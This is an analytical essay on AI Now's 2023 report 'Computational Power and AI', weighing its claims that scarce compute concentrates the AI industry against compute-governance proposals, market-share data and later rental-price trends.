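# AI Now's "Computational Power and AI": does scarce computing power concentrate the AI industry?

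## The 2023 report and its argument

*Computational Power and AI* (2023), by Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West, is a report on compute, the computing power used to build and run AI systems. The AI Now Institute, a New York think tank that studies the social effects of AI, published it on 27 September 2023. ChatGPT had come out ten months earlier, and developers were waiting for the chips that such systems run on. Vipra and Myers West argue that these chips and the data centres that house them are scarce, that a handful of companies control them, and that this control strengthens firms that already dominate the technology industry.

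Vipra was a research fellow at AI Now. She has also worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to her profile at the Institute for New Economic Thinking. Myers West was AI Now's managing director and had been a senior adviser on AI at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for American competition law. In June 2023 the two sent the FTC a shorter version of the argument, *Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers*, in response to its request for public views on the cloud industry. The September report adds a long explanation of the hardware, a survey of what governments were doing, and a fuller list of remedies, mostly antitrust measures such as barring cloud companies from designing chips. It is a primer with policy proposals and contains no statistical model of the market. Much of its evidence comes from press reports, company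 announcements and industry newsletters.

### Compute and its supply chain

Vipra and Myers West use "compute" to mean the number of calculations a task takes, the hardware that performs them, or, most often, the whole stack of chips, software and data-centre equipment that lets thousands of chips work together. The unit for counting calculations is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for very large and very small values.

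Developers need compute at two stages, training and inference. In training, a program works through a vast body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Inference is using the finished model to answer requests. Vipra and Myers West put the final training run of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about $50 million, and the whole effort, including trial runs, at probably more than $100 million. A single answer costs very little, but hundreds of millions of answers can cost more than the training did.

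Both stages consist of enormous numbers of similar calculations that a machine can do at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images, suit this work much better than ordinary processors. In 2023, Nvidia's H100 was the GPU developers most wanted. A server with eight H100s cost roughly $300,000 to $400,000.

The H100's supply chain has few companies at almost every stage. It starts with ASML, a Dutch manufacturer and the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) uses those machines to fabricate chips. TSMC took roughly 70 to 80 percent of the revenue in the most advanced chip production, with Samsung and Intel about a year behind, and was the only company that could make the H100. A fabrication plant cost around $7 billion in 2017 and more than $20 billion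 by 2023, so few newcomers can afford to build one.

Nvidia designs the chips and pays TSMC to make them. AMD and Intel design competing GPUs, but Vipra and Myers West judged both to be at least a year behind. Nvidia's lead also came from owning CUDA, the software that lets programmers use its GPUs for general calculation instead of graphics. Over the years developers have built many code libraries on CUDA and tuned them to the memory and circuitry of Nvidia's chips. A team that switches to AMD has to find or write substitutes for those libraries, retune its own code, and find engineers who know AMD's system. AMD's software, ROCm, was far less comprehensive in 2023, so even a rival with an equally fast chip would have had trouble selling it. Experts whom Vipra and Myers West cite thought that losing CUDA, more than losing the chips, would be the hardest part of US export controls for China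 to overcome.

The cloud companies come last. They buy chips in bulk, install them in data centres and rent out time on them. Amazon Web Services had 32 percent of the cloud market in the first quarter of 2023, Microsoft Azure 23 percent and Google Cloud 10 percent. These shares are an imperfect measure of who controlled AI chips because they cover all cloud computing, most of which had nothing to do with AI. A more relevant figure in the report is that only about 325 to 1,400 of the world's 10,000 to 30,000 data centres could host an AI supercomputer.

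### The argument, step by step

Vipra and Myers West spread their argument across the whole report. Put in order, it has five steps:

1. A developer that wants a competitive large model needs more compute with each generation.
2. A few firms supply that compute, and they cannot raise output quickly.
3. Those firms can therefore ration access and set the terms.
4. AI developers come to depend on them.
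5. The suppliers then gain from keeping AI large-scale and their customers locked in, which leads back to step 1.

As evidence for step 1, the report cites how fast compute use has grown. Before about 2010, the compute that went into AI models doubled every 21.3 months. After deep learning (the method behind today's models) took hold, it doubled every 5.7 months. The largest models used about 100 times as much as other models of their day. Older chips were not a practical alternative, since training a large model on them would cost at least 33 times as much. Vipra and Myers West also consider ways to need less compute. OpenAI researchers had estimated that by 2020 a developer could match a 2012 model with 44 times less compute, whereas hardware progress alone would have accounted for a factor of 11. But the biggest developers also compete hard on algorithms, and a saving open to everyone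 does not help a small firm catch up. Small models trained on the outputs of large ones had looked promising for a few months, until researchers found that they picked up the large models' style better than their abilities.

Some of these numbers support this step of the argument less well than others. Since 2015, compute in the largest models had doubled every 9.9 months, compared with every 5.7 months for ordinary models, so the gap between them would narrow if the trend continued. The report also cites a projection that a single training run would cost more than US GDP by 2037, which is better read as a sign that the growth had to slow.

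Step 2 has the strongest support. The supply chain is narrow, and in 2023 there was direct evidence that production could not keep up with demand. In *AI Capacity Constraints*, the newsletter SemiAnalysis predicted that Nvidia's H100 chip would stay sold out until early 2024, even though Nvidia was raising production to more than 400,000 chips a quarter. Production was limited by a shortage of a special kind of memory and by limited capacity for advanced packaging, in which TSMC joins the processor and memory into one unit.

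How suppliers used this position (step 3) is harder to establish. Microsoft reportedly rationed GPUs among its own teams and considered sharing servers with Oracle. Vipra and Myers West point out that it had begun to list GPU supply as a business risk. In its annual report for the year to June 2023, Microsoft (2023) said that its data centres depended on the availability of land, energy and servers, including GPUs. PYMNTS noted in *Microsoft Emphasizes Importance of GPU Supply for AI* that the report had three passages on GPUs and the previous year's had none. Because Microsoft, the world's second-largest cloud company, was itself short of GPUs, this episode is good evidence of the shortage and of how much Nvidia and TSMC mattered, but poor evidence that Microsoft had power over its own customers.

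Nvidia's DGX Cloud is a better example of a supplier setting terms. Nvidia used the promise of H100s to persuade Microsoft, Google and Oracle to lease it servers inside their own data centres, then rented those servers to AI developers at a premium. The charge against the cloud companies is mostly about motive. In their June comment, Vipra and Myers West wrote that these companies had an incentive to reserve scarce compute for their own models and those of firms they had invested in. That is plausible, but they name no customer whom a cloud company turned away for this reason.

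For step 4, dependence, Vipra and Myers West turn to investment deals. In January 2023 Microsoft committed $10 billion to OpenAI. Azure was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for both training and inference, and Microsoft had the exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models to its cloud customers. Google had paid $300 million for about 10 percent of Anthropic and was its preferred cloud partner. Two days before the report came out, Amazon announced a minority stake in Anthropic worth up to $4 billion. Vipra and Myers West add two older cases, OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit into a profit-seeking partnership and DeepMind's sale to Google, and attribute both mainly to the cost of compute. Myers West was blunter in a remark quoted in *How Big Tech Is Co-opting the Rising Stars of Artificial Intelligence*, saying of any developer working at a meaningful scale, "There really isn't a path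 out of it." The Anthropic deals complicate this a little because they show two cloud giants bidding for the same developer, and a developer that needs any one of three companies is in a better position than one that needs a particular company.

Step 5 is the weakest. It draws on the computer scientist Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which a line of research wins because it happens to suit the machines available. Cloud companies had spent huge sums on machines that suit very large models, so they stood to gain if AI stayed large. They also had ways to keep customers. Google's TensorFlow software worked best on Google's own AI chips, the tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon's Bedrock service sold other developers' models alongside Amazon's own. This shows that cloud companies had an interest in scale, but not that their interest kept models large. Step 1 already offers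 a simpler explanation, that larger models worked better. Cloud companies that train their own models also have a reason to want cheaper ones, because they have to pay for them. Nvidia itself was buying companies that specialised in making models run on less compute, as Vipra and Myers West mention.

### Scarcity and concentration

Compute was scarce in 2023, meaning that buyers wanted more than suppliers could deliver at prevailing prices. Its supply was also concentrated in one firm or a few. Vipra and Myers West often don't distinguish between scarcity and concentration. They write that scarcity gives market power to the companies that control supply, and they cite delays at cloud companies as an example of the harm a concentrated industry does.

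A chip shortage and a concentrated market can each exist without the other. Demand for AI chips jumped within months of ChatGPT's release, and ten chip designers of equal size would also have run short if they had all relied on the same packaging lines. A sole supplier can keep its warehouse full and still charge far more than it could in a competitive market. One direct link between the two is that a monopolist may hold back output to raise its price. But Nvidia was trying to increase production steeply in 2023, so that year's shortage seems to have arisen because demand surged and factories take years to build.

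Nvidia remained the main supplier of AI chips even after the shortage of its H100 eased. In late 2023 buyers waited up to 11 months for the chip. By the following spring the wait was 8 to 12 weeks, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia's H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times drop*, and some customers were reselling chips they had hoarded, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA's H100 AI Chip No Longer Out of Reach* (2024). The most likely cause is that TSMC had set out to double its packaging capacity between mid-2023 and the end of 2024. Tom's Hardware also suggested, in *Wait times for Nvidia's AI GPUs eases to three to four months*, that US export controls may have freed chips that would otherwise have gone to China. Developers who needed tens of thousands of chips at once could still wait months, but for everyone else the shortage was largely over. Nvidia still supplied about 64 percent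 of the AI chips in servers in 2024, by a TrendForce estimate that TechPowerUp reposted.

Only some of the five-step argument depends on a shortage. Step 3 does in part, because a supplier cannot ration what anyone can buy. Step 4 mostly does not. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and OpenAI set up its profit-seeking arm in 2019, years before anyone queued for an H100. If Vipra and Myers West are right about the motive in those cases, the price of compute drove both developers towards richer partners, rather than its availability. A start-up that can get 10,000 chips next month still has to pay for them. The argument about CUDA does not depend on a shortage either, since moving code to another company's chips takes the same work whether Nvidia's are plentiful or not.

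The distinction also affects how to judge a more optimistic view of the cloud market, which the International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre, submitted to the same FTC inquiry as Vipra and Myers West's June comment. The centre urged the agency to be cautious about intervening and treated the chip shortage as a short-term problem in an intensely competitive cloud market where prices were falling. It was right about the H100 shortage, but a shortage can end whether or not buyers have other suppliers to turn to. Vipra's wording also allowed for the shortage to end. In an interview the week after publication, which the AI Now Institute excerpted, she told a reporter that compute was "the constraint right now".

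### Rivalry among the suppliers

The report also contains much evidence that the suppliers were at odds with one another. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among Nvidia's biggest customers, and all three were designing chips to replace Nvidia's, so Nvidia had good reason to want other customers. It gave CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency-mining company, early access to the H100 in November 2022 and later invested $100 million in it. CoreWeave then borrowed $2.3 billion using its Nvidia chips as collateral. By June 2023 Microsoft had signed a deal, potentially worth billions, to rent GPUs from CoreWeave. Nvidia also gave preferential access to Lambda Labs, another small cloud firm.

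This gave developers more competition among cloud providers, but it also showed Nvidia's power, since the company was in effect picking its customers' competitors. In the June comment, Vipra and Myers West said that favouring cloud firms with no chips of their own could itself be anticompetitive. Both readings seem fair, because Nvidia's dominance in chip design weakened the cloud companies' hold on the cloud market.

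The extent of the favouritism is less clear. Vipra and Myers West report observers' claims that Nvidia gave its largest allocations to smaller cloud firms, but this appears to be wrong in absolute numbers. The market research firm Omdia, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*, estimated that Microsoft and Meta each received up to 150,000 H100s in 2023, while Google, Amazon, Oracle and Tencent each received about 50,000. TrendForce, in another release carried by TechPowerUp, said Nvidia gave priority to the largest cloud companies that year and estimated that cloud providers accounted for about 65 percent of demand for high-end AI servers. The claim is more plausible when allocations are compared with market share. Oracle had about 5 percent of the cloud market and Amazon 32 percent, yet by Omdia's estimates they received about the same number of chips.

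Oracle is the other awkward case for the report's argument. Vipra and Myers West call it a surprise success. It offered start-ups compute credits worth several hundred thousand dollars, and its service was cheaper and faster than its rivals' because it had improved the cabling between GPUs. Its customers included the AI start-ups Character.ai and Adept. Some start-ups preferred Oracle because it sold no AI models that competed with theirs, although it had reportedly considered building one. Their preference supports Vipra and Myers West's concern about cloud companies that compete with their own customers, but it also shows that start-ups with that concern had an alternative in 2023.

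Nvidia's software lead also had challengers. PyTorch, a framework Meta developed and then handed to the Linux Foundation, ran on many makes of chip but was not tuned to any of them. OpenAI had released Triton, an open-source alternative to CUDA, but in 2023 it still ran only on Nvidia's GPUs. The start-up MosaicML had brought the performance of AMD's chips close to that of Nvidia's, though it was unclear how well its software would handle very large models. Anthropic and the image-generation company Midjourney were already using Google's TPUs, which made them less dependent on Nvidia but tied them to one of the three big clouds. Vipra and Myers West expected the cost of switching to stay at least moderately high even if software as good as CUDA became available.

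## How compute-governance researchers view the same concentration

Several figures in *Computational Power and AI* come from researchers who draw a different conclusion from them. Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and others measured how fast training compute was growing. Heim compared projected training costs with US GDP, and he and Konstantin Pilz estimated how many data centres could host an AI supercomputer. Vipra and Myers West also cite work led by Tamay Besiroglu, who found that the largest academic model of recent years used only 1 percent as much compute as the largest industry model.

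Heim and Pilz work on compute governance, the use of control over chips and data centres to monitor, steer or restrict AI development. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made a long case for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, published less than five months after the AI Now report. The 19 authors include Pilz, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and five people affiliated with OpenAI. They also cite Besiroglu's work, but nothing by AI Now, Vipra or Myers West. Readers therefore have to work out the disagreement by comparing the two texts, which describe the same supply chain.

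### Why chips are easier to govern than software

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make chips easier to regulate than data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy. The US government, for example, tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A large cluster of chips is hard to hide, since 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts even before cooling (detectability). Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two customers can't use the same capacity at once (excludability). Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, whereas nobody has a good measure of a research team's talent (quantifiability). Only a few companies make advanced chips (supply chain concentration), which strengthens the other three properties because a regulator can track the chips from a few factories.

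These properties have limits. A satellite image may reveal a data centre, but it doesn't show what the machines inside are computing, and most large data centres also do work unrelated to AI.

Sastry and colleagues think compute could improve three capacities of government. They call them visibility, allocation and enforcement, and sketch several mechanisms for each.

Visibility means knowing who is building and using advanced AI. An international chip registry is one way to get it. Makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an AI chip, and auditors could check the registry for missing chips. Each chip would need an identifier that is cheap to add and hard to remove, which is an open engineering problem. But AI chips are so difficult to make that a smuggler could hardly build a secret factory to produce unregistered ones.

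Allocation means influencing who gets compute and when. The most ambitious proposal is a compute reserve, in which one or more governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market prices, then sell them or lease time on them at a pace they choose. In one illustration, the reserve reviews AI progress every six months and, if it finds progress too fast, gives buyers only half of what they ordered. Sastry and colleagues warn that a reserve would probably raise chip prices, tie up public money in hardware that loses value, and give a great deal of power to whoever ran it.

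Enforcement means stopping or punishing rule-breaking. A small processor on each chip could hold a digital licence that expires unless a regulator renews it. The chip would slow down or stop without a valid licence. The chip's producer could administer the scheme. Enforcement is the least mature of the three ideas, and Sastry and colleagues call this technical form of it highly speculative. They also say they disagree with one another about which of the mechanisms, if any, would be desirable.

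All three proposals are easier to carry out because so few companies supply the chips. The concentration that Vipra and Myers West see as a harm to be remedied is, for Sastry and colleagues, part of what makes it feasible to remedy other harms.

### Who controls computing power now

Sastry and colleagues worry about concentrated power, but mostly in the hands of governments. They write that control over computation is now "fairly widely distributed" and that giving a central authority more say over it carries serious risks. A government could use the new powers to suppress dissent or make bad economic decisions, and companies could capture the regulator and use it against their rivals.

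In a footnote to the claim, Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the supply chain for AI chips and large data centres is extremely concentrated. The two statements are compatible only because the claim covers computation in general, including every phone and laptop, which is widely distributed. By the paper's estimate, high-end AI chips were less than 1 percent of the advanced chips produced in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. But the paper's proposals apply to AI chips in data centres, which the footnote describes better than the claim does. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of GPU design for data centres at over 90 percent.

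According to the same footnote, compute providers do not seem to have used their power for political or ideological purposes, though they might in future. AI Now's complaint is mainly economic, so this doesn't answer it. A cloud company can sign an exclusive deal with a developer, or charge a start-up too much, without any interest in politics.

The difference in emphasis is reasonable, because Sastry and colleagues propose new powers for the state and so have a duty to examine how the state could abuse them. They also note that a few companies have far more compute than universities, start-ups and community projects, and say it may become important to narrow this gap, partly because of the risks of concentrated power. Their example of a remedy is public provision of compute, which Vipra and Myers West doubt would change the market by itself.

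### An antitrust case from the safety side

Haydn Belfield, one of the 2024 paper's main authors, had already linked concerns about AI safety and monopoly. In *Compute and Antitrust* (2022), published on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, he and Shin-Shin Hua urged competition authorities to pay attention to compute. The essay appeared thirteen months before AI Now's report, in a debate on longtermism, the view that protecting people in the far future is a moral priority.

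Belfield and Hua argued that compute was a main driver of AI progress, that its suppliers probably had substantial market power, and that regulators would find it easier to handle than data or talent. If a competition authority tries to break up a company's talent, employees may leave. If it orders the company to share data, the order may conflict with privacy law. Chips and data centres are physical, so an authority can count them, transfer them or open them to competitors.

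*Compute and Antitrust* (Belfield 2023), a revised version written with a co-author for a machine-learning conference, suggests that a regulator could split a cloud provider into two companies with similar numbers of data centres, adjusted for quality. Dividing a dominant firm this way would use the same measurability that Sastry and colleagues value for monitoring AI. The paper also covers OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Google, and warns that such dependence could extend the large technology companies' dominance into new markets. AI Now made much the same argument a few months later.

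Belfield's main example is Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, whose processor designs many of Nvidia's competitors license. Regulators feared that Nvidia would restrict its competitors' access to the designs, or that those competitors would stop sharing confidential plans with Arm once Nvidia owned it. Nvidia promised to keep Arm neutral, but the European Commission rejected the promise as inadequate and opened an in-depth investigation. The American and British authorities also opposed the deal, and Nvidia abandoned it. Belfield concludes that a single determined regulator can often stop a merger between chip companies, because they sell to the whole world and cannot easily exclude one country from the deal.

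Measuring market power may be harder than Belfield and Hua suggest, though, because someone has to decide which chips belong to the market before counting them. The Verfassungsblog essay gave Intel 62 percent of the GPU market, Nvidia 20 percent and AMD 18 percent. Those shares cover all graphics chips, including the modest ones built into ordinary computers, and a regulator who relied on them would have thought Nvidia a minor player. The 2023 version drops the percentages and names Nvidia as the most important supplier.

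### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

Most AI developers rent their chips, so cloud companies are in a good position to see who is training a large model. In 2023, Janet Egan and Heim proposed that these companies follow "know your customer" rules like those in banking. A provider would verify the identity of anyone who bought a very large amount of compute and report the largest uses to the government. It would not have to read the customer's data, because it already knows how many chip-hours the customer has bought, on which chips, and how those chips are connected. It needs most of this information for billing.

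President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 took up a version of the idea. It directed the Commerce Department to write rules for identifying foreign customers who rented enough compute to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Sastry and colleagues wrote that this much cloud compute would cost at least $100 million, so the rule would not affect individuals, university labs or start-ups. The true cost was probably much higher. If an H100 runs at 30 percent of its peak speed and rents for about $5.60 an hour, as they assume, $100 million pays for a run the size of GPT-4's, about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a run at the order's threshold costs more than $500 million. The rule would therefore have affected very few customers at first, although the number would grow as compute became cheaper.

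In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and other colleagues proposed four roles for cloud companies. As securers, they would protect AI models and data centres from theft and attack. As record keepers, they would log information regulators could use about large computing jobs. As verifiers, they would check who their customers were and what they were doing. As enforcers, they would limit or cut off customers who broke the rules.

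The largest record keepers would be Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and a regulator that relied on their records and engineers would have a reason to keep them large and cooperative. Each company also has a stake in the outcome. Microsoft would be checking OpenAI, in which it had invested billions, Amazon and Google would be checking Anthropic, and all three would be checking start-ups whose models compete with the ones they sell. Sastry and colleagues see part of this problem. They say that cloud companies should ideally not decide who gets access, because the companies profit from granting too much of it. They want regulators to set the conditions and the companies to carry them out. That would limit a provider's discretion, but the regulator would still depend on the provider for information.

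Trends Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* uses ideas from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied hubs such as the SWIFT financial messaging system, to describe a similar problem. Whoever controls a hub can observe everyone who uses it and can cut any of them off. *The Compute Hierarchy* treats compute as almost a textbook case of both powers. These powers are close to what Sastry and colleagues call visibility and enforcement, except that a cloud company or its home government can have them without any governance scheme. A scheme with good safeguards might therefore restrain a power that already exists, while a poor one would make that power official.

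Identification rules also have a gap, which vertical integration widens. When Google trains a model in its own data centres, it has no customer to identify. The executive order covered such cases by separately requiring developers to notify the government before a frontier training run.

### Would more suppliers make oversight harder?

If concentration helps regulators, then antitrust action that succeeds might make AI harder to oversee. How serious this conflict is depends on the mechanism.

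Reporting duties seem to depend only mildly on concentration. American law requires any business that receives more than $10,000 in cash in a transaction to report it, however many such businesses there are. Nuclear controls are a closer comparison, and one that Sastry and colleagues use. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in the chip supply chain have one, which they count as an advantage for compute. But they also credit the nuclear regime with keeping proliferation low, which suggests that controls can work with dozens of suppliers. Twenty cloud companies would require more inspections and paperwork than three, but a licensing rule could still cover all of them.

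Having more providers would create problems for oversight. Sastry and colleagues note that customers may prefer the providers least able to monitor them, so cloud companies might compete by asking fewer questions. A developer might also divide a training run among several providers to stay below each one's reporting threshold. That was impractical for the largest models in 2024 because their chips had to exchange data constantly, but better methods of decentralised training could make it practical. A legal duty common to all providers and a shared register of large customers would help with both problems within one country, but would help less with providers abroad.

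Controls built into chips are more sensitive to the number of suppliers. If one designer of competitive chips left out the licence mechanism, developers could avoid it by buying from that designer. But if ten chip designers all used TSMC's factories, regulators would still have a single place to register chips or check for a required feature. AI Now's proposals mostly concern cloud companies and chip designers, so Nvidia could face real competition while TSMC and ASML, the most concentrated parts of the supply chain, stayed as they were.

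Sastry and colleagues seem more concerned about how many countries have compute than about how many companies do. They mention that its spread to many countries could make international coordination harder. They also want poorer countries to have more compute, and acknowledge that this may conflict with making coordination easier.

Concentration could also help by making it easier to agree on safety standards. *Can Antitrust Regulations Keep Up With AI?* argues that firms operating at several stages of the supply chain could quickly adopt monitors or shutdown mechanisms in AI chips, but that their close ties also raise the risk of collusion, as in the market for memory chips. Fear of antitrust action might then discourage useful agreements. Belfield and Hua had anticipated this problem in 2022, and thought companies could lawfully agree on security features for AI chips, provided the agreement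 didn't shut out newcomers.

Some security-minded researchers evidently don't think that oversight requires a concentrated market. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a Georgetown University think tank that studies technology and security, makes more competition among compute providers its first policy goal. AI Now's June 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, goes further and argues that the public cannot hold the industry to account without confronting the power of the largest firms. This is the strongest reply to the view that concentration makes oversight feasible. A regulator can find three companies more easily than thirty, but three very rich companies may be better able to resist its decisions. Sastry and colleagues list regulatory capture as a risk but don't weigh it against the convenience of having few firms to regulate.

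### Present harms

Vipra and Myers West also object in passing that some advocates point to export controls as a way to reduce existential risk "while ignoring near-term harms". It isn't clear whom they mean, since the article they cite is about enforcing export controls for national security. The harms they have in mind include high charges to small businesses that depend on dominant firms, unfinished products rushed to market, and damage to the environment. They report that TSMC alone uses 4.8 percent of Taiwan's energy, more than the city of Taipei.

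"Ignoring" is too strong a word for Sastry and colleagues. They discuss unequal access to compute between rich and poor countries at length, and they suggest that reports of compute use could help governments assess AI's environmental costs. They recommend compute controls only for dangers, such as catastrophes, that no fine or lawsuit could remedy afterwards, because the controls are blunt and act before any harm has occurred. They leave other harms to other kinds of regulation.

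That is a sensible limit on a powerful tool, but it excludes most of AI Now's concerns. A bank could discriminate using a model too small to reach a compute threshold. And a regulator could use a chip registry to locate every H100 without learning whether a start-up renting one had any other supplier.

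## Whether scarce compute has entrenched the largest firms

By 2025, start-ups could rent AI chips from many more companies than in 2023. The consultancy Copenhagen Economics, in *Compute for Gen AI* (2025), found evidence of more than 100 providers, including specialised newcomers whose revenue was more than doubling each year. GPUs that rented for as much as $8 an hour in 2023 rented for less than $2 in 2024. In a Google Cloud survey, 93 percent of AI developers and deployers obtained compute from more than one source. The price of using finished models at a given level of performance had also fallen, by a factor of between 9 and 900 depending on the task.

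Amazon Web Services commissioned the study and chose its question, though Copenhagen Economics describes the conclusions as its own. The economists worked from public information and could not establish which of the 100 or so providers were substitutes for one another. For example, a developer that needs 20,000 GPUs in one place cannot replace Amazon with a company that has a few hundred.

A more cautious version of the case comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include companies and regulators. *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (Meyers and Bourreau, 2025) was written with "support and/or input" from Amazon, Microsoft and the French and Belgian telecoms regulators. Meyers and Bourreau argue that investment, innovation and entry are better guides than market shares to a market that is still taking shape. Microsoft and Google were winning AI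 customers even though they were weaker than Amazon in the cloud as a whole. Developers were spending less of their compute on training and more on inference and on adapting existing models, work that a small cloud company can handle. Many start-ups could skip the expensive training run by building on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to run or modify.

Meyers and Bourreau also report that the three largest cloud companies had about 75 percent of the public cloud market but almost all new AI projects on public clouds, which fits their case badly. In a footnote, Copenhagen Economics uses the same source to put the share of new AI projects at nearly 96 percent. This evidence suggests that demand for AI was making the cloud business more concentrated, at least at first.

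### Fixed costs and economies of scale

Vipra and Korinek (2023) made an economic argument for expecting concentration in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, published in the same month as the AI Now report. Their argument starts from the high cost of training a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many uses, and the low cost of running it. Suppose training costs $500 million and each unit of output costs another $1. A developer that sells a billion units has an average cost of $1.50, and one that sells 100 million has an average cost of $6. A single developer could serve everyone at a lower cost than two, because two would have to pay for training twice. Economists call such a market a natural monopoly. Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the most capable models to tend toward natural monopoly, with intense competition among less capable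 models.

In their later version, *Concentrating intelligence* (2025), Korinek and Vipra are less confident. They describe fierce competition among the leading developers, and economies of scale that may concentrate the market in future. In a summary for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek called the frontier "incredibly dynamic" as of October 2024.

Running a model has also turned out to be expensive. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference. Inference compute grows with the number of customers, so it gives a big developer less of an advantage than training does. A leader also has to pay for training again with each new model, and its rivals get another chance to overtake it.

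### How concentrated the market is

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A market of ten equal firms scores 1,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. The three cloud shares in the AI Now report give 32² + 23² + 10² = 1,653, and the remaining firms were small enough to add little. US agencies regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, a threshold they lowered from 2,500 in 2023. They use the threshold to decide which mergers to scrutinize, so a score above it doesn't prove that any firm has done harm.

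Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies the index to the whole supply chain. The figure below for AI accelerators is the square of one firm's share, which is the lowest value the index could take given that share.

| Market | Largest supplier's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud services | 63% for the top three | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 |
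| AI accelerators | 86% | at least 7,396 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% | 8,100 |
| Most advanced lithography | 100% | about 10,000 |

Models and clouds fall below the American threshold, and everything that goes into the chips is far above it. The first row is the least reliable because it comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, so it leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly. The 86 percent share comes from unnamed analysts, and it can't be a share of all AI computing power in use, because Google's own TPUs supply about a fifth of that. TrendForce's estimate of 64 percent for Nvidia in 2024 would still give an index of at least 4,096.

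Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) directly estimates who owns AI chips, which the cloud figures don't show. It converts every chip into the number of H100s with the same peak speed. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million, as listed in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). Those holdings give an index of at least 1,240, again below the threshold. But the trend favours AI Now's argument. Epoch AI estimates that the five companies' combined share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025.

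An index of this kind doesn't measure the ties between stages. OpenAI and Anthropic count as independent firms in the market for models, yet they rent almost all their compute, much of it from companies that have invested in them. They have become less dependent on any one supplier, though. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2023, but by 2026 OpenAI also relied on Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic used Amazon and Google, and had begun renting from SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company.

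The companies that owned the chips also supplied computing power to rival developers. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and Google DeepMind about 1.6 million, though the ranges around the two estimates overlap. OpenAI owned almost no chips, but it was using at least as much compute as the AI laboratory of Google, which owned the most. This counts against the fear that cloud companies would deny compute to their rivals, but only for rivals they had a stake in or a very large contract with. A start-up with neither could have had more trouble getting compute.

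### The cost of entry

A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in President Biden's order, costs about $520 million at the $5.60 per GPU-hour that Sastry and colleagues assumed in 2024. An H100 has a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second. At 30 percent of that speed, it performs about 1.07 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour, so the run takes 94 million GPU-hours.

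Rents have fallen since then. In mid-October 2026 the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour on an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The B200, a newer Nvidia chip with a peak speed of about 2,250 trillion operations per second, had an implied rental price of $9.52 in late November (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

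| Chip and hourly rent | GPU-hours for 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| H100 at $5.60 (2024 assumption) | 94 million | $520 million |
| H100 at $3.53 (advertised, October 2026) | 94 million | $330 million |
| H100 at $2.74 (transactions, October 2026) | 94 million | $256 million |
| B200 at $9.52 (implied, November 2026) | 41 million | $392 million |

The B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 but rents for about 3.5 times as much. Developers presumably pay the premium for its larger memory and its faster links to other chips, which matter most in big runs. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 39,000 H100s or 17,000 B200s working together, and few of the 100 providers are likely to have that many available.

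A well-funded start-up can afford a few hundred million dollars, but a single training run is a small part of what the leaders spend. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If half of that goes to research and training, as in 2025, that half will be nearly 100 times the cost of the cheapest run in the table.

### Whether competitors need ever larger models

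AI Now's argument began with the claim that a competitive developer needs more compute with each generation. The compute used to train individual models has grown more slowly than the report's figures implied. If the largest models had gone on doubling every 9.9 months from GPT-4's 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in early 2023, they would have passed 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> by the middle of 2026. But Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

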